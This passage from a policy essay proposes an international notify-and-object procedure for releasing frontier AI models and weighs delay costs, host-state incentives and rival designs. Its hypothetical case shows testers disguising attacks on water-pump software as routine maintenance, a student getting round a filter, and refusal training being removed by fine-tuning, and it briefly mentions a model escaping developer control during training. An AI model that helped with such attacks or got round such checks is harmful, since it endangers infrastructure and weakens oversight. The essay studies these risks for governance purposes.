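Osmark's institute finds that if a request looks like routine maintenance, Heron breaks into the control software of water pumps in 11 of 20 attempts. On 25 March Osmark objects on the cyberattack ground. It publishes the score, gives the method only to the developer and the other institutes, and asks for a filter that lowers the score to one in 20. A second institute gets a similar result with its own tests, and two more countries object on 30 March.

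Tarvia must now hold the release until 13 May at the latest. It replies on 4 April that the developer is building the filter. On 24 April the testers try again and succeed once in 20 attempts. The objectors withdraw on 29 April, and Heron opens to customers the next day, 15 days late. At 200 million dollars a week, the delay has cost about 430 million. In June a student finds a way around the filter, and the developer closes it within two days because it still controls the model.

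If the developer wants to publish Heron's weights instead, the notice period is three months, so publication is due on 14 June. Osmark objects as before, but the filter doesn't help because it would stay on the developer's computers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht says the easiest argument for critics of open models is the fear that users will train out the guardrails.

The developer trains Heron to refuse such requests and sends the new version to the testers on 6 May. The testers remove the refusals with two days of further training. The case goes to the panel on 11 May. Two weeks later the panel finds, by four votes to one, that no available safeguard would survive publication. It advises keeping the weights private until the pump operators have repaired their software, with a review every three months.

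If the ruling binds Tarvia, customers can still use Heron as a hosted service. If it doesn't, Tarvia can let the developer publish on 14 June, and Osmark will have had 81 days since its discovery to protect its pumps. That is much less than Osmark wanted, but far better than learning of the danger on the day of release. Even a binding ruling might give Osmark only some extra months, because a developer outside the treaty could publish a similar model.

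### The costs of delay

The most common objection to any delay is that rivals will use it to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants development to slow down but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Four weeks is about 8 to 15 percent of that six-to-12-month lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has also argued that a lab that pauses alone mostly changes who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several labs in several countries to stop under conditions they can all verify.

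These are strong arguments against a unilateral pause in training. They are weaker against a standstill on release, because the developer can keep working on its next model, though it loses sales and some of what it would have learned from users. In the quorum example, three objections would wrongly hold up 13 percent of safe models, at an average cost of about 100 million dollars per safe release.

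Anthropic has voluntarily accepted longer delays. It held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This shows that a leading company can tolerate some delay, though a company that is already behind may find it harder.

Delay can also hold back security fixes. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The EU lost access days after Anthropic had offered it. For nearly three weeks, many defenders couldn't use the models to find and repair weaknesses.

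A procedure can avoid most of this damage by giving defenders access during the standstill and exempting updates that only tighten safeguards. Whoever chooses the defenders then gains power. When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, only American companies and agencies got access. Under a treaty, each member should nominate its own hospitals, banks and security teams.

An adversary could also join the treaty and object to everything. The quorum stops it from acting alone, but it might find two friendly governments and an institute willing to support them. Limiting each release to one standstill limits the damage. The treaty could also stop counting a state's objections towards the quorum for a year after the panel rejects, say, three of them. Without such a penalty, members with no frontier models of their own would lose nothing by objecting.

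The adversary might want information more than delay. A detailed account of how Heron attacks water pumps would help anyone planning such an attack. Sharing the methods only among the institutes reduces this risk, but each institute belongs to a government, and members may refuse to share their most dangerous findings with a rival's testers. The panel would then have to judge some objections on evidence that one side hasn't seen.

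## Would the countries that host the leading developers accept it, and through which body?

Heron's release went fairly smoothly because the example assumes that Tarvia, an invented country, had already joined the treaty. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and neither has offered to let another government delay a model's release.

### An uneven trade

A host state would give up some freedom to decide when its companies release a model, and would have to show other countries test results it would rather keep secret. In return, it would learn what its rivals were planning. This looks like a poor exchange for the United States. It produced about 2.7 notable models for every Chinese one in 2024, according to the figures Bengio and colleagues give, so it would send China far more notices than it received.

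The country in the lead also reveals more with each notice. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. It was the more secretive of the two countries, so it had more to lose, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying.

Open-weight models make the exchange more attractive to Washington. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three months' warning of such a release would give American hospitals and power companies time to repair their software. In return, China would learn about closed American models before their release.

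Countries without a frontier developer would gain warnings and a chance to object while giving up almost nothing, but most of them have little to bargain with except access to their customers. The Netherlands is an exception because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate through the same supply chain.

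### Where governments stand

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He has also resisted calls to slow development because he thinks that would help China catch up (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). At home his government relies largely on voluntary promises. The White House and leading developers released a document that *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

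But in September, the same administration proposed an AI incident alert system to China. It seems to object much more to foreign rules than to foreign notices, at least when both countries send them.

China speaks more warmly of global rules. President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards on 17 July, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). But at the WTO it pressed the EU to stop regulators from seeing source code, which suggests its support has limits, and it might be no keener on foreign testers.

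Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 more AI technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. If the proposal leads to licences, China would have a formal decision to announce to other states, something the United States mostly lacks.

The EU has less to lose because it hosts few frontier developers and can already order a foreign model off its market. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the call for control of frontier models that Finland's president published on 21 September, as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and other middle powers. Kazakhstan also signed, although it has spent years blocking a warning procedure for asbestos, which it exports. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories that day.

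Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration in November. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

### Plenty of warnings, no objections

| Initiative | Notice | Hearing | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control, 21 September | Shared reports of serious incidents | Perhaps, through a future institution | No |
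| US–China channel, agreed in September | Alerts about serious incidents | Talks between the two governments | No |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Warnings of incidents and of signs that one is coming | Only a promise to explore a cooperation mechanism | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Not specified | No |

The September call comes closest to proposing a hearing. Its signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting could happen before a release if testers found the dangerous ability in time, or long afterwards if users found it first. The call leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold and whether the developer would have to wait for the meeting.

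The Paris text, which the Dutch government published, has more on companies' responsibilities. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even across borders. But the developers' support for outside evaluation has to be consistent with existing practices, so a foreign institute without prior access gains none.

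Britain's plan is the newest. Its four guardrails are human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that no other government has to accept them yet. The AI Security Institute is due to propose standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

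The American and Chinese governments have gone further in practice than any of the larger groups, though not very far. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time in their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American proposal for an AI incident alert system did not include export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the two presidents had agreed to set up the alert channel and hold another exchange in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). A Chinese official statement then called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

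The White House account calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council's calls it AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A more important difference is in the agendas. Bessent said on 10 November that the countries expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), but China's public summary didn't mention this. Such a comparison would be the closest thing yet to notice before a release.

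A week later nobody had said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The presidents then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This widens a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, and neither government appears to have announced that the alert channel is working.

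### Choosing a host

| Body | Membership | Speed | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Both main host states and nobody else | Hours, if someone answers | Good towards outsiders, but each side's main rival is listening |
| Club of willing states | Whoever joins; at first probably neither main host | Days or weeks, under its own rules | Good if the club is small |
| G20 | Both main hosts, the EU and most large economies | One leaders' summit a year | Poor |
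| United Nations | Nearly every state | Slow | Poor among all members, better in a specialised agency |

Advance notice can work between rival countries. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have told each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Neither can object to a launch. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. China has no such agreement with the United States, but gave Washington some warning before a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

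China's record on direct contacts is less encouraging. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The current AI talks began inside the trade negotiations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A new tariff dispute could easily end the AI talks too. Even if they continue, Osmark would have no seat in them.

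The G20 has the right members but no permanent staff, and the country that holds its yearly presidency has a lot of control. In 2025 Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit. The G20 has had more success creating other institutions. At a summit that Britain chaired in 2009, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which has a small office in Basel and organises peer reviews of members' financial rules. A Manchester Compact could create a similar board for AI, but Trump would have to drop his opposition to global regulation, or at least not see the new board as a form of it.

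The UN has the strongest claim to speak for the people who bear the risk. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding Security Council decision, and no government would show 192 others how its model breaks into water pumps. The UN could reasonably receive the public part of a notice.

The remaining option is a club of countries. It could start with the Paris signatories and the network of testing institutes, and exchange secrets under the security agreements many of them already have. Clubs can grow, as the Antarctic Treaty did from 12 states to more than 50. But a club without either main host would be drafting rules for other countries' models. It would have to reach developers through its members' markets, and China would probably complain of disguised protectionism, as it already does about EU supplier rules.

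A sensible first step might be to use both small bodies. A club would run the whole procedure, including objections and a standstill, while a US–China channel would carry only notices. The two could share a standard form, so that a notice written for one would need little rewriting for the other.

### Inspection, certification or a halt

Three rival designs would give an international body more power than a notify-and-object procedure would. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Their agency would inspect AI projects above a certain size or capability, require audits and restrict deployment. It would deal only with existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such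 as what an AI may say.

Nuclear inspection is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear power, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they choose. AI inspection would have to start with the leading states. Inspection also needs enforcement. North Korea refused the International Atomic Energy Agency access to two sites in 1993 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

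Still, inspection and objection would complement each other. Inspectors could confirm the scores Tarvia reported for Heron, which Osmark can't do alone. But if Osmark had no right to object, it would have to rely on the agency's judgement of which risks matter.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether a country's rules on civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the chips they need. The idea borrows from aviation and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Governments would keep control of their own companies, and the organisation would not need to see every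 model.

A 2021 study by the International Monetary Fund estimated that being put on the grey list cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But the countries it has recently hurt include Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, all signatories of the September call, and the United States has never been on it. Certification would probably put more pressure on middle powers than on the host countries.

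Following a notify-and-object procedure could be a condition for a certificate. Refusing or withdrawing the certificate would then provide the penalty that such procedures usually lack, and objections would give the certifiers early evidence that a country's rules weren't working.

The third design is the 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, so the United States and China should lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that would get round the cap. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

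Objection rights would add little above such a cap, because no releases would be left to object to. They might still help below it, where the cap would not stop a modest model with a dangerous skill. The two proposals rest on different views of the danger. If a model could escape its developer's control during training, a 30-day wait before release comes too late and a halt makes more sense. If the main danger is misuse by customers and criminals, a halt gives up large benefits to prevent harm that a filter or a few weeks of software repairs might prevent.

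### Why a host might comply

Market access is the strongest leverage other countries have. In the quorum example, joining the procedure costs a developer about 100 million dollars per safe release. Suppose that the members close their markets to any developer that skips the procedure, and that the developer's worldwide sales are 200 million dollars a week.

| Members' share of the developer's sales | Weekly loss when shut out | Weeks of exclusion that cost as much as joining |
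|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2 million | 50 |
| 5 percent | $10 million | 10 |
| 25 percent | $50 million | 2 |

Osmark could never deter a developer alone, but a club that included the EU and Japan probably could. These numbers are optimistic, though, because they assume that every member keeps the ban in place while its own hospitals and companies do without the model. A ban also would not deter a developer that gives its weights away.

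The developer's government can answer with tariffs, too. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and two days later Canada dropped the tax, just before the first payments were due. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including France's leading AI developer, Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules. A government that shuts out an American model should expect similar treatment, and small members would be the first to give in. The treaty would need to commit members to a joint response. Since 2023 an EU law has allowed counter-measures against economic coercion, but most possible members have nothing like it.

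Reciprocity works better between the hosts themselves. If Beijing stops sending notices, Washington can stop too, without a court or a vote. Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to add to the bargain, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. An offer of chips might also be worth less than it was, since Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence.

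Members could offer a less overt inducement by sharing the results of their model testing only with governments that send notices. A foreign institute that finds a fault in a model before release spares the developer embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit. This would appeal most to hosts with weak testers of their own. It would appeal less to the United States, which has good testers and wanted them to see new models before the British did.

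Reputation seems to work better on companies than on governments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not, and they are free to send a club of states the sort of notice that Tarvia sent about Heron. Customers such as banks might come to expect these notices. But companies can keep sending them only as long as their governments tolerate it, and in September a request from the White House put Britain's early access in doubt.
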